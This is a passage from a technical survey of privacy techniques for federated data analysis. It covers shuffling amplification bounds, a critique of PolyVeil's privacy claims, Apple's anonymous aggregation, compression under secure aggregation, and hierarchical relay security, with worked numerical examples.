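| 100,000 | 5.7 | 25 | 7,846 | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Distributed Gaussian noise gives an error of 422 at ε = 1 for either number of phones, so shuffling remains much less accurate for sums. Shuffling comes much closer to central accuracy when each client reports one of several options, such as the app that crashed most often.

### Tighter bounds

Early theorems were much looser. The first general one, in *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018), gives ε = 4.9 for 1,000 phones at ε₀ = 1, which is worse than the guarantee without shuffling. For 100,000 phones it gives ε = 0.43. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) improved the dependence on ε₀ by isolating the part of the message distribution that all inputs share.

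The 2020 formula gives a higher ε than necessary. Feldman and colleagues also provide a program that compares the two possible clone counts directly. For 1,000 phones at ε₀ = 1, the program gives an ε of about 0.18, compared with 0.57 from the formula.

The privacy gained from shuffling also depends on the randomiser. Suppose 100,000 phones each report one of k options at ε₀ = 4, sometimes replacing the true answer with a random option. A phone answers at random 3.6% of the time with two options and 65% of the time with 100. More random answers make the target's report harder to pick out. For 100 options, a version of the theorem tailored to this randomiser gives ε = 0.27, compared with 0.53 from the general formula.

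In *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) proved that the 2019 approach of finding the common part is the best of the methods that split messages into shared and leftover parts. They also showed how to compute its bound efficiently for a given randomiser. In their tests, ε fell by at least 10%, and by up to 50% when ε₀ was large and there were few clients. Their upper bounds nearly matched the lower bounds, leaving little room for improvement.

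*Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2022) aimed to roughly double the number of clones, but its proof contained an error, and the corrected version holds only for a restricted class of randomisers. Su and colleagues report that several later papers repeated the error.

### PolyVeil's claim of 0.37

In PolyVeil's scalar protocol, the aggregator reads one noisy message per client, and Vepakomma calculates a per-client ε₀ of 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The aggregator needs only the sum, so a shuffler could hide the senders without changing the result. Vepakomma concludes that this reduces ε to 0.37 for 1,000 clients, using a formula credited to Feldman and colleagues:

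ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · √(14 ln(2/δ)/n)).

This formula lacks the factor √(e^ε₀), which is 49 at ε₀ = 7.8. Without it, the amount of noise hardly affects the result, and Vepakomma reports 0.37 for both ε₀ = 5.7 and ε₀ = 23.2. The formula would give 0.37 even if phones sent their counts without noise, when an aggregator that knew all the counts but one could cross them off and learn the last.

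The theorem doesn't apply here because, with 1,000 clients, it requires ε₀ to be at most 1.46. At ε₀ = 7.8 it needs about 567,000 clients, and even then the resulting ε is still 1.12. It needs so many because 1,000 clients produce an average of 0.4 clones at this ε₀, and two times out of three they produce none. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) sets ε equal to ε₀ when the condition of its bound fails.

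These checks use Vepakomma's parameters but are not in the paper. The first concerns any randomiser with ε₀ = 7.8. Suppose 1,000 phones answer a yes-or-no question, each flipping its answer with probability 1/2,442, and the 999 phones other than the target all hold "no". The shuffled list contains only "no" answers 66% of the time if the target also holds "no", and 0.027% of the time if the target holds "yes". The ratio of these probabilities is e^7.8, so shuffling has not reduced ε below 7.8.

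PolyVeil's noise is closer to Gaussian, which needs a different analysis because Gaussian noise satisfies no finite ε₀ with δ = 0. Feldman and colleagues extend their theorem to randomisers with a small failure probability δ₀, but the result adds more than 2nδ₀ to δ. With 1,000 clients and δ₀ = 10⁻⁶, that is already 0.002. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, replace ε₀ with a single number for each randomiser, the shuffle index, which determines its amplification when there are many clients. They find that shuffling helps a great deal when local noise is large and very little when it is small.

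For Gaussian noise, one can calculate a lower limit on ε directly. Suppose 999 clients have no ones and the target has either none or 100. The aggregator sees 1,000 values y from a standard bell curve, except that one may come from a curve shifted by μ. The list's likelihood if the target has 100 ones, divided by its likelihood if the target has none, is the average of exp(μy − μ²/2) over all the values. The value of δ(ε) is the average amount by which this ratio exceeds e^ε when the target has no ones. With Vepakomma's μ of 1.5, this gives an ε of about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, more than three times the claimed figure.

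With the corrected variance of the decoys, μ is 1.06 and the lower limit falls to about 0.2, so Gaussian noise of that size might achieve 0.37. PolyVeil's noise can't, because it is zero about 1.1% of the time, and the message then reveals the count. Shuffling removes the name from such a message, but if no other client has the same count, only the target could have sent it. No finite ε holds at δ = 10⁻⁶, with or without shuffling.

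### Who runs the shuffler

The shuffler can be an independent company or a mixnet, a chain of relays that each strip and reorder messages. Clients usually encrypt their messages so that only the aggregator can read them. The shuffler then sees who sent each message, when, and how long it was, while the aggregator sees the noisy counts without the senders. According to Su and colleagues, Apple and Google used amplification by shuffling in their exposure-notification statistics.

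If the shuffler and the aggregator pool their records, they can match every message to its sender, and each client's protection falls back to ε₀. With shuffling, setting ε₀ to 5.7 gives 100,000 phones an ε of 1. Without it, an aggregator that initially thinks a client's value is equally likely to be 0 or 100 can become 99.7% sure which it is, compared with 73% at ε₀ = 1. A design that adds less noise because it relies on shuffling therefore depends more on the shuffler keeping its records private.

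Colluding clients do less harm. They can tell the aggregator which messages are theirs, which leaves fewer messages that could be the target's. If 333 of the 1,000 phones do this at ε₀ = 1, the bound rises from 0.57 to 0.66.

A message's contents can also identify its sender, as in the noise-matching attack on PolyVeil's earlier design. Unusual lengths or arrival times can do the same. If a client splits its data over several messages, the shuffler also has to hide which messages came from the same client.

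Model updates are particularly hard to hide. Takagi and Liew show that, with fixed Gaussian noise per parameter, the part of the message distribution that all updates share shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of parameters. This makes their upper bound on ε very loose but doesn't affect the lower bound in the same way. How much shuffling amplifies privacy for large models is an open question.

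### Apple's combination of sampling, anonymity and aggregation

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* proposes hiding which clients took part and revealing only a sum to the aggregator, instead of a shuffled list. Sampling then strengthens privacy even against the server, which it doesn't do when the server chooses the participants.

1. The operator publishes a "recipe" with the query, the noise, the probability q that a phone takes part and the minimum number of reports B.
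2. Each phone uses its own random numbers to decide whether to take part.
3. A participating phone adds its part of the noise and splits the result into two encrypted shares. It attaches a one-time token that proves the report comes from a real device.
4. The shares travel through several relays to the two aggregators, which release their totals once at least B reports have arrived.

Two separate parties handle the tokens. One checks the phone and limits how many tokens it gets, but doesn't know what they are for. The other issues tokens for a particular purpose without knowing which phone will use them. Phones request tokens at random times, so the time of issue doesn't reveal when a phone reports.

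If a sum has privacy ε for the phones in it, hiding which phones were sampled reduces this to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), where q is the probability that a phone is sampled. With ε = 1 and q = 0.02, ε falls to 0.034. In the paper's training example, each sum has noise of 5.1 times the update limit, and each phone joins about 50 of the 2,500 rounds. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the total ε is 8.3 if the server knows which rounds each phone joined and 0.8 if it doesn't.

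Hiding which phones take part lowers the total privacy loss because that loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the server knows the participants, a phone incurs the full loss in each of 50 rounds, for a total of √50, or about 7. If the server doesn't know them, the phone incurs one-fiftieth of that loss in each of all 2,500 rounds, for a total of √2,500/50 = 1. The noise and the accuracy are the same in both cases. Phones could also hide the sample by sending shares of zero whenever they don't take part, but at q = 0.02 this would require about 50 times as many messages.

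The security proof holds even if an attacker controls one of the two aggregators and up to half of B devices. The attacker learns only the number of reports and the sum over the honest devices that took part. Devices that don't take part can occasionally send dummy reports to obscure the number of reports.

If both aggregators pool their shares, they recover every message, but without names. The remaining protection comes from shuffling and sampling. For phones reporting one of many categories at ε₀ = 4, with 10,000 reports and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the paper gives an ε of 0.61 from shuffling alone. The 2022 analysis with the flawed proof gives the same figure, while the 2020 method gives about 0.9.

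This fallback works only if each message has substantial noise of its own. If the 1,000 phones add only their distributed share of 13.3, a count of 100 among zeros stands out even without a name. The aggregators can limit the damage from a later break-in by adding up shares in small groups and deleting the originals. This doesn't protect against an honest-but-curious aggregator that keeps every share it receives.

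## Sending less: compression and privacy

Clients can shorten a message by rounding its values, sending only part of it, or condensing it into a few numbers. A shorter message reveals less only under certain conditions.

### What shortening a message does for privacy

Shortening a message that is already private can't weaken its privacy guarantee. Suppose a phone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 422 to its count, which by itself gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and gets 247. If it rounds this to 200 before sending, the aggregator learns no more than it would from 247, because it could have done the rounding itself. Rounding to the nearest hundred shortens the message from 13 bits to six and raises the standard deviation of the noise only from 422 to 423.

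Careless processing of the noisy values can still ruin the accuracy. If phones clip them to between 0 and 100, a phone with a count of 0 reports about 45 on average, and adding more phones doesn't remove this bias. Chaudhuri, Guo and Rabbat (2022) warn of the bias in *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* and design the noise and the rounding together.

In one of the schemes that Chaudhuri and colleagues build on, a phone with a count of 37, on a scale of 0 to 100, sends a single bit. It sets the bit to 1 with probability 37%, then flips it with probability 27%, which gives ε = 1. The server reads a 1 as 158 and a 0 as −58, so the expected value is exactly 37. The error has a standard deviation of 107, compared with 141 for Laplace noise sent at full precision. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a private message needs fewer bits as ε falls, because there is less information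 left to send.

Compression alone gives no differential privacy guarantee. Without the flip, a phone with a count of 0 always sends 0 and a phone with 100 always sends 1, so δ would have to be 1, as for an exact sum. Rounding 37 to 40 fails in the same way, because a count of 34 never produces 40.

Randomly choosing what to send can strengthen a privacy guarantee, provided the observer doesn't learn the choice. Suppose each phone has counts for ten apps and reports only one, chosen at random. The server adds noise of size σ to each app's total and multiplies the result by ten to make up for the missing reports.

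- An observer who knows which app a phone chose looks for a shift of up to 100 in that total, so μ = 100/σ.
- An observer who doesn't know can expect only an average shift of 10 in each of the ten totals. When the noise is large, μ is roughly 10√10/σ = 32/σ.

A phone that reported all ten counts, with the same noise in the final totals, would also get the second value. Hiding the choice therefore cuts communication by nine-tenths with almost no loss of privacy. If the observer knows the choice, the same privacy requires about three times as much noise.

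### PolyVeil's matrix and its single number

Vepakomma's PolyVeil has a full version and a compressed version. In both, a client with 100 private bits starts by building a matrix.

1. It turns each bit into a 2 × 2 block. A 0 becomes the block with ones on the diagonal, and a 1 becomes the block with ones off the diagonal.
2. It places the 100 blocks along the diagonal of a 200 × 200 matrix M and fills the rest with zeros. Each row and each column then contains a single 1.
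3. It draws K decoys, which are random matrices that also have a single 1 in each row and column.
4. It computes D = αM + (a weighted sum of the decoys), where the decoys' weights add up to 1 − α.

In the full version, the client sends D to the aggregator, which takes 320 kilobytes at 64 bits per entry. In the compressed version, which is the scalar version from the earlier analysis, the client condenses D into the single number αs + η, which takes eight bytes.

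The client computes the number from the matrix, so the aggregator can't learn more from the number than from the matrix. The paper is inconsistent about how the client computes it. The formula adds up all 10,000 entries in odd rows and even columns, while the privacy analysis counts only the 100 of these that can carry a bit. The earlier results for the scalar version also assume 100 entries. If the client added up all 10,000, the noise would be about five times as large, and almost no messages would reveal a count outright.

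### An ε of two million

For the matrix, Vepakomma uses 39,602 decoys with equal weights. Each entry of D then has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.00035, and entries where M has a 1 are larger by α. When α equals that standard deviation, the signal in a single entry becomes detectable, and the paper's bound gives an ε of about 2 million.

The bound is so large because it sums a worst case over all 40,000 entries. In that worst case, the noise in each entry is 51 standard deviations from its mean, and a change in the client's bits shifts the entry by α. Each entry then contributes about 51 to ε, for a total of about 2 million.

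This overstates the leakage, because changing all 100 bits affects only 400 entries and noise of 51 standard deviations practically never occurs. If we treat the noise as Gaussian, the 400 shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so μ = √400 = 20. This corresponds to an ε of about 290, which is still too large to be a useful privacy guarantee.

Under the paper's bound, ε = 1 requires α to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the signal in an entry is less than a millionth of the noise. Vepakomma concludes that the guarantee is meaningful only when nobody could detect the signal anyway, and that Gaussian noise would work equally well.

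### Does #P-hardness protect the matrix?

At larger α, the paper relies on computational difficulty instead. In principle, the aggregator's best attack is to consider every possible M and calculate how likely random decoys are to produce the rest of D. This likelihood is a sum over all the ways of drawing the decoys. Counting the nonzero terms requires computing the permanent of a matrix, which is a determinant without the minus signs. Computing permanents is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Each term is a volume that is also #P-hard to compute.

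Vepakomma states two limits of this argument in section 6.4. Hard parts don't prove that the whole sum is hard to compute, since a determinant is also a sum over all permutations and is easy to compute. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that never compute the likelihood, such as searching for the nearest permutation matrix or training a neural network. Vepakomma reports that several such attacks, analysed in Appendix B, fail at the protocol's operating parameters, but security against every efficient attack remains a conjecture.

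This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's α of 1/400 and 39,602 equally weighted decoys. At each position in the matrix, about 198 decoys have a 1, with a standard deviation of about 14. A true entry gets extra weight equal to about 99 decoys, so it is about seven standard deviations above the noise.

The aggregator knows that M consists of 2 × 2 blocks, so it can determine each bit from the four entries of its block. Suppose a block of D has 0.0048 and 0.0051 on the diagonal, and 0.0074 and 0.0077 off it. The diagonal entries add up to 0.0099 and the other two to 0.0151, so the bit is 1. Comparing the two sums gives the wrong answer about once in a trillion bits. The aggregator can recover all 100,000 bits of 1,000 clients this way without computing a permanent.

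Random weights don't prevent the attack. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, the noise grows by a factor of √2. A true entry is then five standard deviations above the noise, and the comparison is wrong for fewer than one bit in a million.

As in the scalar version, equal weights allow an exact test for true entries. The decoys contribute a whole number of equal units to each entry, while M adds 99.25 units to each true entry, so the true entries are those with a fractional number of units. The matrix therefore does not satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with any finite ε and δ below 1 when the weights are equal, as the paper's theorem assumes they are.

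Using fewer decoys doesn't help either. The hardness result requires every entry of D to be at least α. Section 6.4 suggests that about 20 decoys are enough, but its formula for the noise is too small by a factor of 14. With 20 decoys, at most 21 of the 200 entries in a row can be nonzero, and most bits are visible at once. The condition at α = 1/400 requires about 12,000 decoys. True entries are then 3.9 standard deviations above the noise, and the four-entry comparison is wrong for only about one bit in 19,000.

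### What the matrix buys

The aggregator can compute only the total number of ones from the single number, but the matrices also let it count how many clients have a 1 at each of the 100 positions. The server subtracts the noise total as before, but one entry at a time, so the noise aggregator has to know the decoys, or at least their contribution to every entry that might be needed. Weighted sums of the bits work in the same way. Vepakomma contrasts this with additive secret sharing, which needs a new message for each new statistic.

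Clients can get the same flexibility from secret sharing by sharing their 100 bits separately. With 1,000 clients, each total needs ten bits, so a client sends 1,000 bits to each of two servers, or 250 bytes in all. The matrix is 1,280 times larger. The servers can compute any weighted sum of the bits over all clients from the 100 totals, so they can answer later questions of this kind without contacting the clients.

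### Why masks limit compression

Masking makes it harder to keep messages short. Suppose each of 1,000 phones reports which of a million apps crashed most often on it. Identifying one app takes about 20 bits. With secure aggregation, the simplest method is for each phone to make a list of a million numbers, with a 1 for its app and 0 for all others, then mask the list and send it. At ten bits per number, each phone sends 1.25 megabytes.

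Chen, Özgür and colleagues (2022) prove in *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* that, for n clients and d options, n·log d bits per client are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor. For each phone, this is about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is far less than the full list but a thousand times more than the name of the app.

The length of each message depends on n because a masked message has to be as long as the masked sum. The messages and the sum are all numbers modulo the same integer, and the server learns only the sum. For the server to learn about 1,000 apps, the sum needs enough bits to encode that information, and so does each message.

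Masking also limits which compression methods work. The server can't decompress messages one by one, so decompressing their sum has to give the sum of the updates. This holds for methods that multiply the update by a fixed matrix, but not for sending only the largest entries or using shorter codes for common values.

A *sketch* is a compression that works under masking. Suppose two clients hold the updates (5, 0, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 2, 0). Under a public random rule, the first number of the sketch is entry 1 minus entry 3, and the second is entry 2 plus entry 4. The clients' sketches are (5, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (6, 1). From this sum, the server estimates entry 1 as 6 and entry 3 as −6, although the true totals are 8 and 2. A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are right on average over all random rules, and longer sketches have smaller errors.

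### How many bits private updates need

When the server will see only a noisy sum, clients can send a less precise one. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, calculate how short the messages can be under these assumptions:

- Each of n clients holds a vector of d numbers with length at most c.
- The server sees only the sum of the messages modulo an integer, and this sum has to satisfy differential privacy.
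- The squared error must match the central model's up to a constant factor.
- The estimate must be right on average.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, order min(n²ε², d) bits per client are then necessary and sufficient. A scheme that combines a sketch with distributed discrete Gaussian noise uses order n²ε²·log n bits per client when n²ε² is at most d.

The term n²ε² comes from balancing the errors from noise and sketching. Noise adds a squared error of about dc²/(n²ε²) to the average update. A sketch of m numbers adds at most 2dc²/m, which equals the noise error when m is about 2n²ε².

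The lower bound depends on requiring the estimate to be right on average. When n²ε² is below d, a server that receives nothing and always answers zero has a squared error of at most c², which is lower than the noisy average's. Without the requirement, this estimate would count as a solution, even though it is useless for training.

This paper defines ε through Rényi differential privacy, and with Gaussian noise each ε corresponds to a value of μ. For the 1.66-million-parameter model with n = 1,000 clients, ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ means μ = 0.237, so n²μ² is about 56,000. A sketch of 112,000 numbers, a fifteenth of the model's size, would at most double the squared error. At 16 bits per number, the upload would fall from 3.3 megabytes to 225 kilobytes.

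Making the sketches much shorter would save little with the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, because its keys and shares take another 224 kilobytes per client.

### Independent choices need fewer bits

In *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023), each client instead chooses its own random part of the update. In the basic scheme, an update has d entries, each either c or −c.

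1. A client sends each entry with probability b/d, so it sends b bits on average.
2. The client and the server share the random seed for the choice, so the client doesn't have to send the positions.
3. For each entry, the server adds up what it received, rescales the total and adds Gaussian noise before releasing the result.

For general updates, each client first spreads its update's content evenly over all entries. The scheme then needs only about n·min(ε, ε²) bits per client, because the errors from 1,000 independent choices partly cancel. A sketch shared by all clients makes the same error for each of them, so the error doesn't shrink as clients are added.

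The table applies the formulas from the 2023 paper to 1,000 clients and the 1.66-million-parameter model. The formulas leave out constants, the dependence on δ and some logarithmic factors, so the results show only orders of magnitude. The last column gives the squared error as a multiple of the central model's.

| Model | Bits per client | At ε = 1 | At ε = 0.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
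| Local noise | ⌈ε⌉ | 1 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | n²·min(ε, ε²) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1 |
| Trusted server | n·min(ε, ε²) | 1,000 | 10 | about 1 |
| Shuffler | n·log d·min(ε, ε²) | 21,000 | 210 | about 1 |

The low figure for the trusted server doesn't apply to an honest-but-curious aggregator, because the central model protects clients only from people who see only the released result. That protection also requires that those people not learn which parts each client chose.

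To protect clients from the aggregator, Chen, Song and colleagues have each client add its own noise and send several messages through a shuffler over several rounds, so the aggregator doesn't know which client contributed which part. They conclude that secure aggregation can't benefit from hiding this, because it requires all clients to send the same parts.

### Sketches in practice

Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested their sketches on next-word prediction with a model of about four million parameters and 1,000 clients per round. The noise is given relative to the limit on an update's length, as in the earlier experiments by Kairouz and colleagues on the same data. Uploads don't include keys and shares.

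| Noise | Sketch | Bits per parameter | Upload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 10 | 5.0 MB | 21.90% |
| 0.3 | 5 times shorter | 2.4 | 1.2 MB | 21.68% |
| 0.5 | none | 10 | 5.0 MB | 21.21% |
| 0.5 | 5 times shorter | 2.4 | 1.2 MB | 21.11% |
| 0.5 | 10 times shorter | 1.2 | 0.6 MB | 20.74% |

The preprint's abstract reports compression to under 1.2 bits per parameter without a significant loss of accuracy, while the conference version gives 1.78 bits. The experiments allowed accuracy to fall by up to 4% of its original value, and the drop from 21.21% to 20.74% is within that margin.

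As the theory predicts, more noise allows more compression. Updates could be made about four times shorter without noise, and ten times shorter at a noise of 0.5, before accuracy fell by more than the margin. On handwriting recognition with 100 clients per round, 0.24 bits per parameter were enough at a noise of 0.5, with a loss of at most 1%, but significant compression wasn't possible without noise.

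A smaller model trained without compression scored more than five percentage points lower than the larger model. It had about 200,000 parameters, which made it similar in size to the larger model's update after fivefold compression.

### Sparse updates under masks

A *sparse* update contains only some of the entries. When updates are masked, clients have to agree on which positions to send, because a mask cancels only if its partner is added at the same position. The positions can also reveal private data. For example, a keyboard model's largest changes may be in the entries for words the user recently typed.

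In *FedREP* (2023), clients propose their most important positions, and then every client sends its entries at the agreed positions. Suppose 1,000 clients each propose 100 positions in the 1.66-million-parameter model, and the agreed set has 100,000. Each client sends and receives at most 1.2 megabytes in total per round, compared with 1.6 for ordinary sparsification without agreement. The proposals are random enough to satisfy differential privacy, but even at the most private setting, the formula gives an ε of about 19 per round for the positions alone. The entries at those positions need separate protection.

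*Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) introduces SparseSecAgg, in which clients send only a small fraction of their parameters under masks. The paper measures privacy by the number of honest clients included in the sum for each parameter, so privacy is stronger when clients send more parameters. If each of 1,000 phones sends 1% of its parameters, each sum covers about ten phones. If the phones chose their parameters independently, each would send an average of 0.7 parameters per round that no other phone sends, and the server would see those values individually.

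### Hiding the positions from two servers

*PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using two servers, at least one of which must be honest. Each client sends only part of its update, and neither server learns which part.

1. The client divides its update into blocks of B consecutive entries and picks k blocks at random.
2. It multiplies these blocks by a factor that makes up for the missing ones, so that the result is right on average, and sets all other blocks to zero.
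3. It sends each server a short key, which the server expands into a full-length share of this vector.
4. The servers add up their shares over all clients and jointly add Gaussian noise to the total.

The keys are based on *distributed point functions*, a way of secret-sharing a vector that is zero almost everywhere. Each server's key produces one random seed per block. For blocks the client didn't pick, the two servers have the same seed, so their expanded shares cancel. For blocks it did pick, the seeds differ, and the client supplies a correction that makes the shares combine to the right values. A server can't tell which of its seeds match the other server's, so it doesn't learn which blocks the client picked.

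An update of 8.4 million entries can be split into 2,048 blocks of 4,096. A client that picks 32 of these blocks sends about 131,000 values, one sixty-fourth of the update. At 64 bits each, the values take about 1 megabyte, and the seeds and other key material add only a few kilobytes. If the servers knew which blocks the client chose, the larger sensitivity could require up to 64 times as much noise.

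Asi and colleagues report that hidden blocks reduce communication for an update of eight million entries from 64 megabytes to about 1 megabyte. The standard deviation of the noise rises by only about 10% for a sum over 100,000 clients at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. In the example with 32 blocks, the random choice of blocks adds about another 4% to the squared error.

A common sketch would save nothing at this scale, because n²μ² is about 560 million for 100,000 clients, far more than the number of entries. The 2022 lower bound doesn't apply to PREAMBLE, because it assumes a client's message is as long as the sum the server receives. In PREAMBLE, each server expands a short key into a full-length share.

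Sending blocks instead of scattered entries makes the scheme practical for the servers, because expanding one seed into thousands of values is much faster than setting up a new seed for each value. For an update of D entries, the servers' work in PREAMBLE grows only with D, whereas it would grow with k × B × D if each entry had a separate key. Clients can also prove that at most k blocks are nonzero and that the update's length is within the limit, without revealing which blocks those are or what they contain.

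If the two servers pool their shares, they recover each client's chosen blocks without noise, because they add noise only to the total.

### Can a small leak save communication?

Sketches and sampling produce an approximate sum. Chou, Kliewer and Yener (2026) prove in *Private Sum Computation* that when the sum must be exact, allowing some leakage doesn't shorten the messages at all. In their model, each of L clients holds a string of random bits, and the server computes the sum of the strings bit by bit, modulo 2. The clients encode their strings with keys drawn from a common pool of random bits. Even if the server colludes with up to L − 2 clients, what it learns about the other clients' strings beyond their sum must be at most a fraction α of the maximum it could learn.

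Each client must send at least one bit per input bit, whatever the value of α. Only the number of random bits needed falls, by a factor of 1 − α. The table shows the minimum for 1,000 clients with 16 bits each.

| α | Bits sent per client | Key bits per client | Random bits in the common pool | Allowed leakage in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 15,984 | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 16 | 12 | 11,988 | 3,996 bits |
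| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 7,992 | 7,992 bits |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 15,984 bits |

A simple way to reach these figures is for each client to mask only a fraction 1 − α of its bits and send the rest unmasked. At α = 0.5, each client needs eight fewer key bits but exposes eight private bits.

The minimum key length for each client assumes that every additional colluding client changes the leakage by the same amount. Without this assumption, some clients could use shorter keys if others used longer ones, but the total key length would stay the same.

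Under the same assumption, Chou and colleagues show that the keys in any optimal protocol must be shares of the common pool in a secret-sharing scheme. Any 999 of the 1,000 keys determine the whole pool, and each key reveals an equal part of it.

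## Passing messages through relays

Relays add up clients' messages so that fewer reach the server. With 20 relays that each add up the messages of 50 phones, the server receives 133 megabytes per round instead of 6.7 gigabytes for the 1.66-million-parameter model at 32 bits per parameter. Unlike compression, relays don't reduce how much each phone uploads, but the phone sends its message only as far as its relay, so the design suits networks with slow links to the server. In *hierarchical federated learning*, edge servers close to the clients act as the relays.

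Because a relay could read bare counts, clients use masks that let it add up their messages but cancel only at the server.

### Relay security and server security

*Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies a network of U relays with V clients each. Client v of relay u holds an input W_{u,v} and a secret key Z_{u,v}, and sends its relay one message X_{u,v} computed from the two. Relay u computes one message Y_u from what it receives and sends it to the server. The server or any relay may collude with up to T clients, which hand over their inputs and keys. The protocol must meet two requirements. In them, W stands for all the inputs and C for what the colluding clients know.

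- **Relay security:** I(X_{u,1}, …, X_{u,V}; W | C) = 0 for every relay u.
- **Server security:** I(Y_1, …, Y_U; W | total, C) = 0.

The symbol I(A; B | C) is the mutual information between A and B for someone who already knows C. A value of zero means that the messages reveal nothing beyond what the observer already knows, however much computing power the observer has. The server is allowed to learn only the total, and a relay isn't allowed to learn even that. In this model, the colluding clients can belong to any relay, but relays don't pool records with each other or with the server.

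### Two relays with two clients each

Clients 1 and 2 report to relay A, and clients 3 and 4 to relay B. A trusted third party draws three random numbers from 0 to 999 as the first three keys, then chooses the fourth so that all four sum to zero modulo 1,000.

| | Count | Key | Message to the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 37 | 508 | 545 |
| Client 2 | 82 | 731 | 813 |
| Client 3 | 5 | 264 | 269 |
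| Client 4 | 60 | 497 | 557 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 184 | 0 | 184 |

Relay A adds 545 and 813 to get 1,358, and sends 358, the sum modulo 1,000. Relay B adds 269 and 557 and sends 826. The server adds 358 and 826 to get 1,184, which is 184 modulo 1,000, the correct total.

Relay A sees 545 and 813. For any two counts, exactly one pair of keys produces these messages, and all pairs are equally likely, so relay A learns nothing about the counts. Relay B also learns nothing about them. Client 4's key depends on the other three, but relay B doesn't know the keys of clients 1 and 2, so the keys 264 and 497 look to it like independent random numbers.

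The server receives 358 from relay A and 826 from relay B. The keys behind relay A add up to 239 and those behind relay B to 761, so they cancel modulo 1000 when the server adds the two numbers. The subtotal behind relay A is 119, but the server can't determine this because every combined key is equally likely. For example, a subtotal of 100 with a combined key of 258 would also give 358. The server's two numbers are therefore a random pair that adds up to 184 modulo 1000.

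Suppose relay A colludes with client 3 and learns its key, 264. The remaining keys must add up to 736, but relay A doesn't know client 4's key, so the keys of clients 1 and 2 could still be any pair. Relay A learns client 3's count and nothing else.

If relay A also recruits client 4, it knows that the keys of its own two clients add up to 239. It subtracts this from 358 to get its clients' subtotal, 119. It still can't separate 37 from 82, but learning the subtotal breaks relay security. The scheme therefore tolerates one colluding client but not two.

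The server gains less from collusion. If it colludes with clients 1 and 3, it learns that clients 2 and 4 together hold 142, which it could also compute by subtracting the two colluders' counts from the total.

### How short messages and keys can be

Zhang and colleagues prove that every scheme needs at least the following, for each number in a client's input:

- one number from each client to its relay
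- one number from each relay to the server
- one key number held by each client
- max{V + T, min{U + T − 1, UV − 1}} random numbers in the common pool from which the third party makes all the keys.

They also construct a scheme that reaches all four minimums at once. It needs a large enough modulus, and its clients and relays only do addition, as in the example.

A client's message must be able to take at least as many values as its input, because the server has to recover the total. If the server already knew every other client's input and key, the total would give it the remaining client's input exactly, and only that client's message could supply the missing information. The relay's message has the same minimum length because the input also has to pass through it. Neither argument uses the security requirement, so masks add no communication here beyond that due to the larger modulus.

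The key has to be as long as the input because the relay must learn nothing from the message. If the relay sees 545, every possible count must remain as plausible as it was before. Each count must therefore produce 545 with a different key, or the server couldn't recover the right total, so there must be at least as many keys as counts.

The pool of random numbers must satisfy both requirements. A relay sees V masked inputs and must learn nothing about them, so the pool needs V independent random numbers beyond the T that colluding clients have revealed. The server sees U messages and is allowed to learn only one total, so the pool needs U − 1 random numbers to hide the rest, again beyond the T keys the server knows. The table applies this to 20 relays with 50 phones each.

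| Colluding phones | Random numbers needed against relays | Needed against the server | Pool size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 19 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 29 | 60 |
| 333 | 383 | 352 | 383 |
| 949 | 999 | 968 | 999 |

Without relays, 1,000 phones need a pool of 999 keys at every level of collusion. With the smaller pool that relays allow, the third party generates less randomness but still sends out 1,000 keys, because every phone has to receive a key as long as its input. The smaller pool therefore doesn't make distributing keys easier, which is the advantage Zhang and colleagues claim for it.

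The smaller pool is also dangerous if relays combine their records. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from its construction. Suppose the designers allow for ten colluding phones, so that all 1,000 keys come from 60 random numbers. Two relays together see 100 masked counts. The 100 keys masking them come from 60 random numbers, so they satisfy 40 independent equations, which the relays can use to cancel the keys and get 40 equations in the phones' counts. With a modulus near 2^17, these equations carry up to 680 bits, while 100 counts contain at most 666 bits of uncertainty. With enough computing power, the relays could probably work out every count. A pool of 999 prevents this, since even all 20 relays and the server together would learn only the total. One company may well run several relays, so the larger pool is safer.

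### Where collusion makes relay security impossible

No scheme works once T reaches (U − 1)V, the number of clients that belong to other relays. A relay that colludes with all of those clients knows their inputs and keys and can compute every message the other relays send. Those messages and its own are all that the server receives, so the relay can compute the total, subtract the colluders' inputs, and learn its own clients' subtotal. Longer keys can't prevent this, because the server must be able to recover the total from the same messages.

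The limit is 950 colluding phones for 20 relays with 50 phones each, and 500 for two relays with 500 phones each. With a single relay, the requirement fails even without collusion, because the relay sees everything the server sees.

### Dropouts

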